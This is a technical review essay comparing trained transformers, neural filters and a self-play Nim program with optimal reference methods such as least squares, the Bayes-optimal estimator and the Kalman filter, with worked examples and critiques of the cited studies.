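*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reports that a transformer trained on noiseless rules in 20 dimensions performed comparably to least squares. After 20 examples, least squares has no error, while the transformer's squared error, divided by the number of dimensions, was 0.02. After 40 examples it was 0.0006. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also used 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples, but concluded that transformers are orders of magnitude worse than least squares even in their training conditions. Both conclusions can hold because, without noise, only rounding limits the accuracy of least squares, so an error of 0.0006 is small in absolute terms but orders of magnitude larger than the error of least squares. The ridge estimator that Hill and colleagues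 ran was also several orders of magnitude worse than least squares, so a large ratio alone does not show that a network is doing something other than regression.

A transformer could in principle do better. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any precision. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) constructs one that directly computes the least-squares solution for simple regression. But both papers construct the weights mathematically, which does not show that training would find them.

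Raventós and colleagues studied what transformers learn when trained on a limited set of rules. They drew M rules in 8 dimensions from a Gaussian, trained transformers on only those rules with 16 noisy examples per sequence, and tested them on new rules from the same Gaussian. For the new rules, the finite-task estimator is the frozen reference and ridge regression is the matched reference.

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the finite-task estimator and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the finite-task estimator did. More training sequences per rule made the transformer more like the finite-task estimator below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules, and more like ridge regression above it. Above the threshold, it matched ridge regression on new rules, although the finite-task estimator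 would have had a lower training error.

One possible explanation is that the transformer cannot tell so many rules apart. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the finite-task estimator's prior by replacing each rule with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, and chose the width that worked best on new rules. At moderate numbers of rules, the transformer still did better than the blurred estimator.

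### Training on a cap of the sphere

The new rules in that experiment came from the same region as the training rules. Goddard and colleagues instead left a whole region out of training. Their rules were unit vectors in 10 dimensions, which lie on a sphere. They trained twelve models on sequences of 50 examples, each model with rules from a cap, meaning all rules within some angle of a fixed pole. This half-angle ranged from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They tested each model on rules from narrow bands, the furthest of which began 175° from the pole.

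Without noise, models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. For caps of about 120° or larger, the error was low and roughly the same in every band, as if the model had trained on the whole sphere. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 moved this change to about 135°, but using 3 dimensions, or 2, 3 or 10 layers, left it near 120°. Models trained on too few distinct rules did badly even on new rules from inside the cap.

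The excluded region is smaller than the angles suggest. In 10 dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers 94 per cent of all rules and a 135° cap more than 99 per cent. Excluded rules can still be far from the training rules, as a rule at 175° is 55° from the nearest rule in a 120° cap. In 3 dimensions, a 120° cap covers only 75 per cent of the sphere, so the share of rules covered cannot by itself explain where the change occurs.

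### Why the Bayes-optimal estimator fails outside the cap

The posterior probability of a rule is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the examples. The prior for a cap gives every rule outside the cap a probability of zero, so the posterior probability of those rules stays zero however many examples arrive. As more examples arrive, the posterior concentrates on the rules inside the cap that fit them best.

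Take a cap of 45° and a true rule at 175°. The nearest allowed rule is 45° from the pole, on the same side as the true rule, so the two are 130° apart. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

2 − 2 cos 130° ≈ 3.3.

Noiseless least squares has an error of 0 here, because 49 examples are more than enough to determine 10 unknowns.

Goddard and colleagues plot the error of the nearest allowed rule as the error of the Bayes-optimal estimator, but the nearest rule is only a limiting case of that estimator. Without noise, no rule in the cap could have produced the examples, so Bayes' theorem divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. With noise, the posterior is defined, but its mean averages over many rules on the sphere and so lies inside the sphere. For the 45° cap, using this mean could reduce the error to 2.9 at best.

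This reference is easy to beat. A model that ignored the examples and always predicted zero would have an error of 1, and at 175° the nearest allowed rule has a larger error than that for every cap smaller than about 115°. Goddard and colleagues report that models trained on caps of 45° or more did better outside the cap than the Bayes-optimal estimator, but for the smaller caps this is weak evidence that they had learned the general rule. The low error for caps above 120° is much stronger evidence, because it is close to the error of least squares, which is the matched optimum for noiseless data with this many examples.

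These models also did worse than the training optimum when given only a few examples, where knowledge of the cap should improve predictions. Models trained on caps of up to about 90° did beat least squares on short sequences of familiar rules, while those trained on caps above 120° performed about as well as least squares.

This may be partly because a wide cap provides little information. Before seeing any examples, the best guess is the mean of the cap, and the table shows its expected squared error. Predicting zero would give an error of 1.

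| Half-angle of the cap | Error of the best first guess, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 45° | 0.42 |
| 90° | 0.93 |
| 120° | 0.999 |

Learning where the cap is barely reduces the error at 120°, and it doesn't reduce the error for any cap once the network has seen 10 noiseless examples. The Bayes-optimal estimator's training error is therefore hardly lower than a general estimator's. This cannot be the full explanation either, because in 3 dimensions knowing a 120° cap reduces the first error to 0.94, about as much as knowing a 90° cap does in 10 dimensions, yet the change still came near 120°. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of the threshold to future work.

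### Larger targets and unfamiliar directions

Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless problems with 20 equations and 5 unknown coefficients. They then tested it with coefficients ten times larger, which also made the targets ten times larger, and left the input distribution unchanged. Gradient descent, a standard solver that improves its estimate in repeated steps, still reached the same order of precision in a fixed number of steps, while the transformer's squared error rose by a factor of 10^8.

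The change of scale accounts for a factor of 100 in squared error, because a method with the same relative error makes errors ten times larger on targets ten times larger. The remaining factor of 10^6 means that the relative error rose a thousandfold. How bad this is in practice depends on the original error. If the squared error rose from 10^-7 to 10, for example, the predictions would still be roughly right, since a typical squared coefficient is now 100, but they would have lost nearly all of their precision.

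Liu and colleagues also found a limit on transformers' accuracy under the training conditions. Earlier papers had suggested that each layer of a transformer performs something like one step of an iterative solver, because the error falls with depth. In their tests the error fell quickly at first but hardly improved between 32 and 64 layers, levelling off at about 10^-8, almost a million times higher than the error of gradient descent. They trace this to multiplication, which solvers use constantly. A single layer of standard attention cannot square numbers exactly, and an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply got its squared error down only to 10^-6. Models with a different architecture, built from multiplications and additions, reached an error of about 10^-13 when applied repeatedly. But Liu and colleagues had trained those models to reproduce individual steps of gradient descent,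 so the models did not have to discover the algorithm.

The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Goddard and colleagues count a normalised error below 0.01 as good generalisation, but Liu and colleagues would not consider that precise at all. The two groups also test different shifts. All the rules on the sphere have the same length, so moving to another part of it does not make the targets larger. Goddard and colleagues did find that models trained on caps of 45° or more could handle shorter rules, which give smaller targets.

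Hill and colleagues trained transformers on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space, then tested them on inputs from the other 10 dimensions and from the full space. The transformers did much worse on both than on inputs from the training subspace, while least squares worked in all three cases. Restricting the rules instead of the inputs gave very similar results. The transformers' errors also differed from those of an estimator that runs least squares on only the part of each input within the training subspace, so the transformers were not simply doing that.

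These failures are evidence that the network does not implement least squares, but not that it is suboptimal on its training distribution. If all the training rules lie in one subspace, the Bayes-optimal estimator assigns zero probability to every rule outside it, so it fails on those rules too. If the training inputs lie in one subspace, the training loss does not depend on what the network does with other inputs, so networks with the same optimal training error could behave completely differently on them. A cap is different because even a small one contains rules that vary in every direction.

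### Inferring an algorithm from its symmetries

Many algorithms can produce nearly the same outputs on data similar to the training data. One way to tell whether a network implements a particular algorithm is to change the examples in a way that has a known effect on that algorithm's answer. The table lists three such changes.

| Change to the examples | Effect on the least-squares prediction | Result for transformers |
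|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of every target | Reverses its sign | Fails after training on a small cap |
| Multiply every target by ten | Multiplies it by ten | Relative error rises about a thousandfold |
| Rotate every input in the same way, including the new one | No change | Fails when the rotation leads out of the training subspace |

The first result follows from Goddard and colleagues' experiment. Every rule at 175° is the negative of a rule at 5°, so a model that responded correctly to a change of sign would handle the 175° band even after training on a 15° cap. The models trained on small caps did not handle it, so they lacked a symmetry that least squares has.

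Ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent from zero have the same three symmetries as least squares, so failing any one symmetry test counts against all three estimators. Passing the tests is less informative because it does not show which estimator a network resembles. Distinguishing them requires conditions in which their predictions differ, such as noisy targets with few examples.

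How much a failure proves depends on what counts as "implementing" least squares. A solver that uses ordinary 32-bit numbers breaks down once they exceed about 3 × 10^38, but it is still a least-squares solver. A transformer could likewise perform approximate regression that works only for numbers of a size similar to those in training. The scaling test rules out a general solver but not an approximate one with a narrow working range, which could be confirmed only by examining the network's internal computation.

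### When optimality survives a shift

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, give conditions under which a transformer trained on one distribution of tasks remains near-optimal on another. They prove that its expected squared error under the new distribution, not counting noise, is at most

4R√((χ² + 1)E) + 2B.

Here R bounds the size of the noise-free targets, and E is the amount by which the transformer's error exceeds the Bayes optimum in training conditions. B is the error of the frozen Bayes-optimal estimator under the new task distribution. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far that distribution is from the training distribution.

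If the new tasks all come from a part of the training distribution that had probability p, with their relative frequencies unchanged, then χ² + 1 = 1/p. For tasks that made up 1 per cent of training, this multiplies √E by 10, which better training can offset by reducing E. For tasks outside the training range, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no information. Experiments on such tasks show success with wide caps and failure with subspaces.

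The bound can also be very loose within the training range. For a model trained on the whole 10-dimensional sphere, the band beyond 175° has a probability of about 4 × 10^-11, which multiplies √E by about 160,000. Yet the model of Goddard and colleagues did about as well there as elsewhere. (Strictly, the theorem does not cover their experiment, because Gaussian inputs put no limit on the targets.)

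The term B becomes small as the number of examples grows, because the examples eventually outweigh the prior. In the earlier N(0,1) example with the mean moved to 3, the frozen estimator's error is 5.5 times the matched one's after one reading, but only 9 per cent higher after 100 readings. Ma and colleagues prove for broad classes of regression problems that no estimator's error can fall at a faster rate, even if the estimator is designed for the new distribution. The proof covers only rates, so the transformer's error may still exceed the matched optimum's by a constant factor.

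Demir and Doğan propose correcting already trained networks by changing the attention temperature, a number that controls how strongly a transformer concentrates on a few parts of its input. In their simplified model, the error at temperature τ has the form a/τ² − b/τ + c, which is smallest at τ = 2a/b when a and b are positive. The values of a and b depend on the new noise level and on the means and covariances of the new inputs and rules, so the correction uses the kind of information available to a matched reference but not to a frozen one.

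Training on the test distribution may not give the best result. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) cites a theoretical study in which error grew as the training and test task distributions moved apart, although a perfect match was not always optimal. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that convolutional decoders learned better when trained at an SNR different from the test SNR.

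### Reading out a transformer's implied prior

Goddard and colleagues ask what prior would produce the predictions their models make outside the cap. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example showing that point predictions alone cannot answer this. A rule has two coefficients, and the only data point is the input (1, 1) with target 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that expects one coefficient to be near zero, there are two likely rules, roughly (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the posterior mean is the same. For the new input (1, −1), both priors therefore give a mean prediction of 0, although the likely targets are centred on 0 under the Gaussian prior and close to 1 or −1 under the other.

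Aswadi and colleagues recover the implied prior by letting the transformer generate data. They supply a random input, draw a target from the transformer's predicted distribution, add the pair to the sequence and repeat many times. They then fit a rule to the completed sequence by least squares. This rule is a draw from the implied prior if the sequence started empty, or from the implied posterior if it started with real examples.

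For a transformer trained on 8 rules, the implied prior matched the training rules, and after examples from a familiar rule, the implied posterior matched that of the finite-task estimator. After examples from a new rule, it matched neither the finite-task posterior nor the one corresponding to ridge regression. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network follows neither posterior or the method fails in this case because it assumes that the order of the examples does not affect the network in the long run.

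The result can also depend on when training stops. With 32 training rules, the transformer first resembled the Gaussian posterior and later moved towards the finite-task one, so the same network could look general or specialised.

The method needs a network that outputs a probability distribution, but the models of Goddard and colleagues output a single number. The method could answer their question about the prior only for models retrained to output a distribution.

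### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call a task a "Bayesian wind tunnel" if it has a known posterior and too many possible rules to memorise. They compare the network's entire predicted distribution with the exact one, which is a stricter test than comparing averages.

The paper's regression task has 3 dimensions, 6 noisy examples and a Gaussian prior. The relative entropy between the transformer's distribution and the exact Bayesian one was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for a network of similar size without attention. Two Gaussians of equal width differ by 0.034 nats when their means are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. This is a good approximation, but it falls short of the "exact" inference that the paper claims for its tasks in general. The test also used the training distribution, so it provides little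 evidence about performance under other conditions.

The paper does test longer sequences, on a task that requires tracking a hidden state. The average error in the entropy of the prediction was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. Agarwal and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position, because the error grew smoothly, with no jump at step 20. The error at 50 steps is still small, but it is almost 400 times the error at 20 steps, and an exact recursion would have had no error at either length. Kim and colleagues' recurrent decoder passed a much stricter length test.

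In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) tested whether transformers can infer the type of rule behind a set of examples. In one task, the rule either shifts the numbers 0 to 15 by a constant, wrapping around, or pairs inputs with outputs at random. If the two types are equally likely beforehand, three examples that fit a shift raise its probability to 99.5 per cent. A transformer learned this task fairly well with ordinary numbers. It failed when every sequence replaced the numbers with new arbitrary symbols, even though the start of the sequence gave their order. Relabelling would not affect an ideal Bayesian reasoner. A model 112 times larger also failed, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the failure.

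### What the small models show about language models

The experiments with small models show that next-step training can produce a network that generalises better than the estimator that is optimal for its training distribution. But thresholds such as 120° or 2^14 rules do not apply to large language models. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks, or how to measure their diversity. Without a known distribution of tasks, there is no posterior to calculate and so no optimal reference for language in general.

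Dalal and colleagues gave leading language models an artificial task with a known posterior. The models' predictions changed in broadly the right way, but their calibration error was about 55 times that of a small transformer trained for the task. Dalal and colleagues describe this figure as directional, because for the language models they could use only the five most probable outputs and a small number of samples. The comparison also favours the small transformer, which was trained on the exact prior that defines the reference posterior. A language model may start from a different prior and still update it correctly.

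Symmetry tests do not need a prior, so they are easier to apply to language models. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites an experiment that described the same graph to a language model in different words. Changing only the description changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. An algorithm that worked on the graph itself would give the same answer for every description.

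Some remedies may also carry over to language models. Demir and Doğan report that adjusting the attention temperature improved question answering by GPT-2 and Llama2-7B when the examples in the input were noisy. Both models are old and small by current standards. Question answering also has no known optimum, so the result does not show how much error remains. Aswadi and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method for reading out a prior would work on language models.

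Rezaee also distinguishes between computing an answer and directing another program to compute it. A language model that can run code could pass all three symmetry tests for regression by calling a least-squares routine. This would be the sensible way to solve the problem, but the tests would then measure whether the model chose and used the routine correctly, rather than what its network can infer from the examples.

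## Tracking with neural networks and the Kalman filter

In tracking, unlike in linear regression, the hidden quantity changes within a sequence, so a filter has to update its estimate after each reading. The Kalman filter does this with the lowest possible mean squared error if motion and sensor are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the filter has the correct model. Real tracking problems rarely meet all these conditions, and neural filters often beat the Kalman filter when they don't. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, found that this advantage can come from tuning alone. Their neural filter beat a standard Kalman filter on two radar tasks, but lost on both after they tuned the Kalman filter on the same data.

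### Predicting and correcting

Suppose a quantity takes a random step of variance 1 between readings, and each reading has noise of variance 2. The last estimate was 10, with an error variance of 1, and the next reading is 13. The Kalman filter then updates its estimate in three steps.

1. It predicts the new value. The steps average zero, so the prediction is still 10, but the unknown step raises its error variance to 1 + 1 = 2.
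2. It calculates the gain, which is the prediction's share of the total variance, 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.
3. It moves the estimate towards the reading by that fraction, to 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 11.5. The error variance falls to (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.

The error variance has returned to its starting value, so the gain stays at 0.5. A filter that starts with a different variance settles at these values within a few readings.

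Usually the state x is a vector, such as a position and a velocity. It changes according to xₜ = Fxₜ₋₁ + wₜ, and the sensor returns yₜ = Hxₜ + vₜ. The matrix F describes the motion, H describes the sensor, and the noises w and v have covariances Q and R. Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues (2021), in *KalmanNet*, give the general form of the three steps, which is equivalent to

x⁻ = Fx, P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q

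K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

x = x⁻ + K(y − Hx⁻), P = (I − KH)P⁻.

Here P is the error covariance, K is the gain, and the minus sign marks a prediction.

The filter is optimal if F, H, Q and R are correct, the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, and the filter starts with the right mean and covariance. Without Gaussian noise, it is only the best linear filter, as *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) notes. Its correction is always proportional to the difference between the reading and its prediction, so it cannot discount probable bursts of noise as the matched turbo decoder does. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay, 2021) leaves Gaussian noise out of its conditions because the best Q and R are the same whether or not the noise is Gaussian.

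When the motion or the sensor is nonlinear, engineers use approximations. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) linearizes the motion and sensor functions around the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter (UKF) passes a few chosen points through the original functions. A particle filter tracks many weighted guesses and approaches the optimum as their number grows, but it needs far more computation.

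### When the measurement noise changes

Now let the measurement variance in the example rise from 2 to 6. The frozen filter keeps its gain of 0.5, so each new error combines half of the prediction error with half of the measurement noise. Its error variance V settles where

V = 0.25(V + 1) + 0.25 × 6,

which gives 2.33. The matched filter has a prediction variance of 3, a gain of 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3 and an error variance of 2.

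A filter could detect this change from the readings alone, because the variance of the difference between reading and prediction rises from 4 to 2.33 + 1 + 6 = 9.33 for the frozen filter. The rise shows up within a few dozen readings. As with the turbo decoders, a fair comparison for a learned filter that adapts would therefore be a Kalman filter that also re-estimates the noise. If both variances had tripled, the gain would not have changed, and the frozen filter would still be optimal.

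### Why the true noise variances can be the wrong settings

If the training data include the true states, engineers can easily estimate the noise by computing the covariance of xₜ − Fxₜ₋₁ for Q and of yₜ − Hxₜ for R. These are the best settings as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

Suppose instead that half the targets move by +1 at every step and the other half by −1. Across all targets, the steps still have mean 0 and variance 1, so noise estimation produces the same filter as before, with a gain of 0.5. But each target keeps going the same way, and the filter lags behind it. With measurement variance 2, the mean squared error at gain K is

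((1 − K)/K)² + 2K/(2 − K),

where the first term is the squared lag and the second comes from the measurement noise. The error is 1.67 at K = 0.5 and reaches its minimum of 1.25 at K = 2/3. To have that gain, the filter needs a step variance of 2.67 in its settings, although the true variance is exactly 1. More data would only make the estimate of 1 more precise. Even the filter with the better gain is far from optimal, because a Kalman filter that included speed in its state would work out each target's speed, and its error would shrink towards zero.

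Greenberg and colleagues prove that a similar problem affects radar. A Doppler radar measures how fast a target moves towards or away from it. The filter needs the target's direction to interpret this speed, but the direction it has is noisy. For example, if a target 5 kilometres away crosses the line of sight at 250 metres per second, a sideways location error of 100 metres shifts the direction by 0.02 radians and adds an error of 5 metres per second to the Doppler reading. In their simplest simulation, noise estimation recovered the sensor's true noise. Tuning for squared error instead raised the Doppler noise setting about 13-fold relative to the location noise and cut the mean squared error by 44 per cent.

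Their second proof, for a lidar sensor with noise only in the measured distance, appears to be wrong. The distance noise has variance r₀, which averages to r₀/2 in each coordinate over all directions, and they conclude that the filter should use a smaller value. But the proof assumes that the difference between reading and prediction is equally large in every direction, and it is larger along the line of sight. With r₀ = 1 and a prediction variance of 1 in each coordinate, their formula gives a gain of 3/4 and a squared error of 2(1 − K)² + K² = 0.69. Using r₀/2 gives a gain of 2/3 and the minimum error, 0.67. The noise is dependent from step to step but uncorrelated, which is enough for the Kalman filter to remain the best linear filter. Tuning did reduce the error by 10 per cent in simulated driving, probably because the vehicles turned and accelerated while the filter's model assumed constant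 velocity.

### Tuning the Kalman filter like a network

The tuning method of Greenberg and colleagues treats Q and R as trainable weights. It runs the filter over the training trajectories, computes the squared error against the true states, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It writes each matrix as LLᵀ, where L is triangular with positive diagonal entries, so that the matrix remains a valid covariance. For the radar problem, this means training 31 numbers. F, H and the filter's equations do not change.

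The experiments covered five kinds of simulated target, with 1,500 targets for training and 1,000 for testing in each case. Each kind was tracked with four versions of the filter, an ordinary and an extended Kalman filter with the measurement noise in either Cartesian or spherical coordinates. Tuning reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations of target and filter. The table compares the ordinary Cartesian filter with the best of the four versions.

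| Targets | Ordinary, noise estimated | Ordinary, tuned | Best version, noise estimated | Best version, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified radar | 151.7 | 84.2 | 92.8 | 79.4 |
| Near, constant velocity | 25.0 | 24.8 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| Far, constant velocity | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| Changing speed, no turns | 107.5 | 101.6 | 107.5 | 100.3 |
| Free motion | 125.9 | 118.8 | 125.9 | 117.9 |

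Switching to an extended filter would also have produced most of the 44 per cent gain in the first row. Tuning gains 14 per cent over the best untuned version in that row and less than 7 per cent elsewhere. But the best version is hard to identify in advance, and tuning makes the choice matter less. Tuning also reduced the error more than using the radar's true measurement noise did. In free motion with spherical coordinates, the error was 145.6 with estimated noise, 139.3 with the true measurement noise and 117.9 after tuning.

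The neural filter used recurrent networks to predict the target's acceleration and both noise covariances at each step, then applied the Kalman equations. On the last two tasks in the table, its error was lower than the standard Kalman filter's but higher than the tuned Kalman filter's. Greenberg and colleagues conclude that the network's advantage over the standard filter came exclusively from optimisation. But the network could have copied the tuned filter by predicting zero acceleration and constant covariances. Its higher error therefore shows that training missed a better solution that the network could represent, and leaves open whether a better-trained network would benefit from nonlinearity. In their appendix, a variant that also predicted the sensor matrix beat the tuned filter on targets without turns, although its estimates of its own uncertainty were very poor.

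The tuned Kalman filter also did well under distribution shift. Greenberg and colleagues trained all three filters on one range of accelerations and tested them on lower and higher ranges, and the tuned filter again beat the other two. They also tuned it on each of the five kinds of target and tested it on the others. It beat noise estimation in most pairings and lost the rest by small margins. All these filters are frozen, so the comparisons do not show how much tuning for the new targets would help.

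### KalmanNet with a wrong model

Greenberg and colleagues argue that in ten earlier studies the network had an unfair advantage because nobody had optimised the Kalman filter to the same extent. One of these studies, by Revach and colleagues, introduced KalmanNet, which keeps the filter's structure but computes the gain with a recurrent network. KalmanNet is given the equations for the motion and the sensor but not the noise covariances, and it trains on trajectories with known true states. Revach and colleagues trained it on 20-step trajectories from a linear system, with the correct equations, and tested it on 200-step trajectories. Its mean squared error was −21.90 dB, compared with −21.91 dB for the Kalman filter, which also had the true covariances. A recurrent network without the equations had an error of −20.98 dB at 20 steps and 58 dB at 200.

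Revach and colleagues then generated data with a motion matrix rotated by 10 or 20 degrees and built the unrotated matrix into both filters. KalmanNet's error was about half the Kalman filter's (3 dB lower) and close to that of a Kalman filter with the true matrix. KalmanNet had trained on data from the rotated system, so the test was not a distribution shift for it. The Kalman filter could have used the same data, since the motion matrix can be estimated from the true states by linear regression. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) estimates the matrix this way in a test on circular motion. Methods that used the estimate nearly matched the optimal filter, while the paper's own networks, which did not use it, had a small remaining gap.

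A harder test used the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. Revach and colleagues generated the data with a fifth-order approximation of the motion and gave the filters a second-order one. The table shows mean squared errors in dB. The reference is an EKF that has the fifth-order equations.

| Inverse measurement noise (dB) | EKF, correct equations | EKF, wrong equations | KalmanNet, wrong equations |
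|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20.4 | −19.5 | −19.7 |
| 20 | −30.4 | −23.6 | −27.1 |
| 30 | −40.4 | −33.5 | −35.4 |
| 40 | −49.9 | −41.2 | −41.7 |

KalmanNet always had a lower error than the extended Kalman filter (EKF) given the same wrong equations. But at the lowest noise level, its error was only 0.6 dB lower, and still 6.5 times that of the EKF given the correct equations.

The criticism that the baseline was untuned applies only partly here. Revach and colleagues report tuning the classical filters' covariances whenever the model was wrong, usually by grid search. But a grid search can cover only a few parameters, and simple covariance matrices can miss much of the benefit of tuning. When Greenberg and colleagues restricted tuning to diagonal matrices, they achieved about two thirds of the full gain in free motion and a quarter for targets with changing speed.

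When the sensor measured the Lorenz state in spherical coordinates, KalmanNet beat an EKF with the correct equations by about 15 dB at an inverse noise level of 20 dB. The EKF is only an approximation for a nonlinear sensor, so this does not contradict the optimality theorem. A particle filter would have been a better reference, but the one tested had only 100 particles and did worse than the EKF at that noise level.

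### Where the comparison stands in 2026

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, learned filters can come close to the matched Kalman filter but cannot beat it. Whether they beat well-tuned classical filters on nonlinear or changing systems is still open, partly because researchers often give the two kinds of filter different information.

Liu, Walker and Jain (2026) acknowledge in *Model-Free Neural Filtering* that they gave the classical filters and the neural networks different information. The classical filters had the equations and noise parameters of five nonlinear systems. The six networks, each with about 100,000 weights, received neither but were trained on 20,000 trajectories with known true states. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the best filter of each kind.

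| Task | Best classical filter | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic re-entry | 0.626 (UKF) | 0.631 |
| Tracking from bearings only | 180.9 (UKF) | 168.1 |
| Lorenz 96, a chaotic system | 0.048 (UKF) | 0.052 |
| Linked pendulum | 0.080 (EKF) | 0.092 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.287 (EKF) | 5.702 |

The best network was always Mamba or its successor Mamba-2, which carry a hidden state from step to step, much as a Kalman filter does. They came impressively close to the classical filters on the first four tasks without being given any equations. Their one win, on the bearings task, is weaker evidence than it looks. The UKF had the lower mean absolute error there, 73 against 82, and lost on root-mean-square error because of a minority of large errors. The particle filter's error was twice the UKF's, so with its 1,024 particles and fixed settings it was far from optimal. Liu, Walker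 and Jain did not tune the classical filters exhaustively.

*Nonlinear Dynamic Factor Analysis With a Transformer Network* (2026) better separates the effects of information and method. It compares a transformer with a Kalman filter estimated from the training data, a Kalman filter given the true linear parameters, and a particle filter given the true process. The estimated Kalman filter has to learn from data, as the transformer does, while the particle filter approximates the best performance attainable with full knowledge of the process. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) takes a small step towards treating the baseline and the network equally by including an EKF with one number tuned on validation error.

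When conditions change during a run, the reference is usually a Kalman filter that keeps the original system's matrices. *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks* (Tang, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) trained Mamba and the transformer GPT-2 on 10,000 random linear systems so that they could infer a new system from its outputs. The Kalman filter, which had each test system's matrices, was the most accurate. The paper then replaced the system with another halfway through each run. Both networks recovered, Mamba faster, while the Kalman filter's error stayed high because it still had the old matrices. A Kalman filter that switched to the new matrices would have been optimal throughout, and comparing the networks with it would have shown how fully they recovered.

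In another of their tests, each noise value was an average of 15 random terms, so successive values were correlated. The networks beat a Kalman filter that treated the noise as independent. Adding the past noise terms to the state gives a matched filter here too, because it makes the problem an ordinary linear one again. The state then has just over 100 numbers instead of 5.

Results for changes in noise level are mixed. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) reports errors close to the optimal Kalman filter's when the measurement noise differs between training and test, though the network's uncertainty estimates were not always reliable. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) tests filters on an abrupt, unannounced change in the motion noise. In heavy measurement noise, the error was 8.7 dB for the paper's adaptive network, 14.0 dB for the Kalman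 filter and 23.7 dB for the original KalmanNet, which does not adapt.

In a test with gradual changes, the same adaptive network had an error of −13.4 dB, compared with −24.2 dB for EM-KF, a classical method. The paper describes this as retaining over 55 per cent of the performance gap, which appears to be the ratio of the two decibel figures. The network's error was 10.8 dB higher, so its squared error was 12 times that of EM-KF.

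## Nim and chess endings as games with known best play

Optimal play is known for every position in Nim and in chess endings with few pieces. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, used Nim to show that a method that had mastered chess failed on a board with seven heaps. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, found that a strong chess program chose a wrong move in fewer than 4 of every 100,000 endgame positions. A tester can therefore check whether any given move is right, but the error rate still depends on which positions the tester picks.

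### The winning rule of Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is based on adding the heap sizes in binary without carrying, so each column of the sum is 1 if that column contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the binary sizes are 011, 100 and 101, and their sum is 010, or 2.

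A player who faces a sum of zero loses against best play. In every other position, the winning moves are the ones that make the sum zero. Here the only winning move is to reduce the 3 to 1, which changes 011 to 001. Flipping the same bit in the 4 or the 5 would raise it to 6 or 7, which is illegal because players cannot add counters.

The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap, so a move from a sum of zero always makes the sum non-zero. From any non-zero sum, some heap has a one in the sum's leftmost non-zero column, and reducing that heap by the right amount brings the sum back to zero. A player who does this once can do it on every later turn, and so makes the last move, because the empty board has a sum of zero. The rule holds for any number of heaps of any size.

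### Self-play training on five, six and seven heaps

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its policy network suggests moves, its value network estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The two networks then train on the results of the searches and games. Zhou and Riis built a small program of this kind for Nim and trained it separately on three boards. On the five-heap board, its policy network chose winning moves far more often than a random player would, but on the seven-heap board it was hardly better than random.

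The table shows how often the value network correctly distinguished won positions from lost ones. The last column gives the score for calling every position a win for the player to move, if all positions count equally.

| Starting heaps | Positions | Value network | Always answering "win" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | 90% | 90% |
| The same and 11 | 46,080 | over 60% | 92.5% |
| The same, 11 and 13 | 645,120 | about 50% | 94% |

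Zhou and Riis tested the five-heap network on every position, so its 90 per cent is no better than giving the same answer every time. For the larger boards they drew 10,000 random positions, but they do not say whether they balanced wins and losses. Giving the same answer every time would score 50 per cent on a balanced sample and far more than the networks did on an unbalanced one. The networks could do worse than a constant answer because self-play labels the winner's positions as wins and the loser's as losses, so about half the training labels are losses.

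The policy network did best on familiar positions. At the start of the five-heap game, it gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes 7 counters from the 9, but the network gave 97.4 per cent to taking 8. The search then ran about four million simulations, a thousand times the number of positions in the game, but tried the winning move only about nine times.

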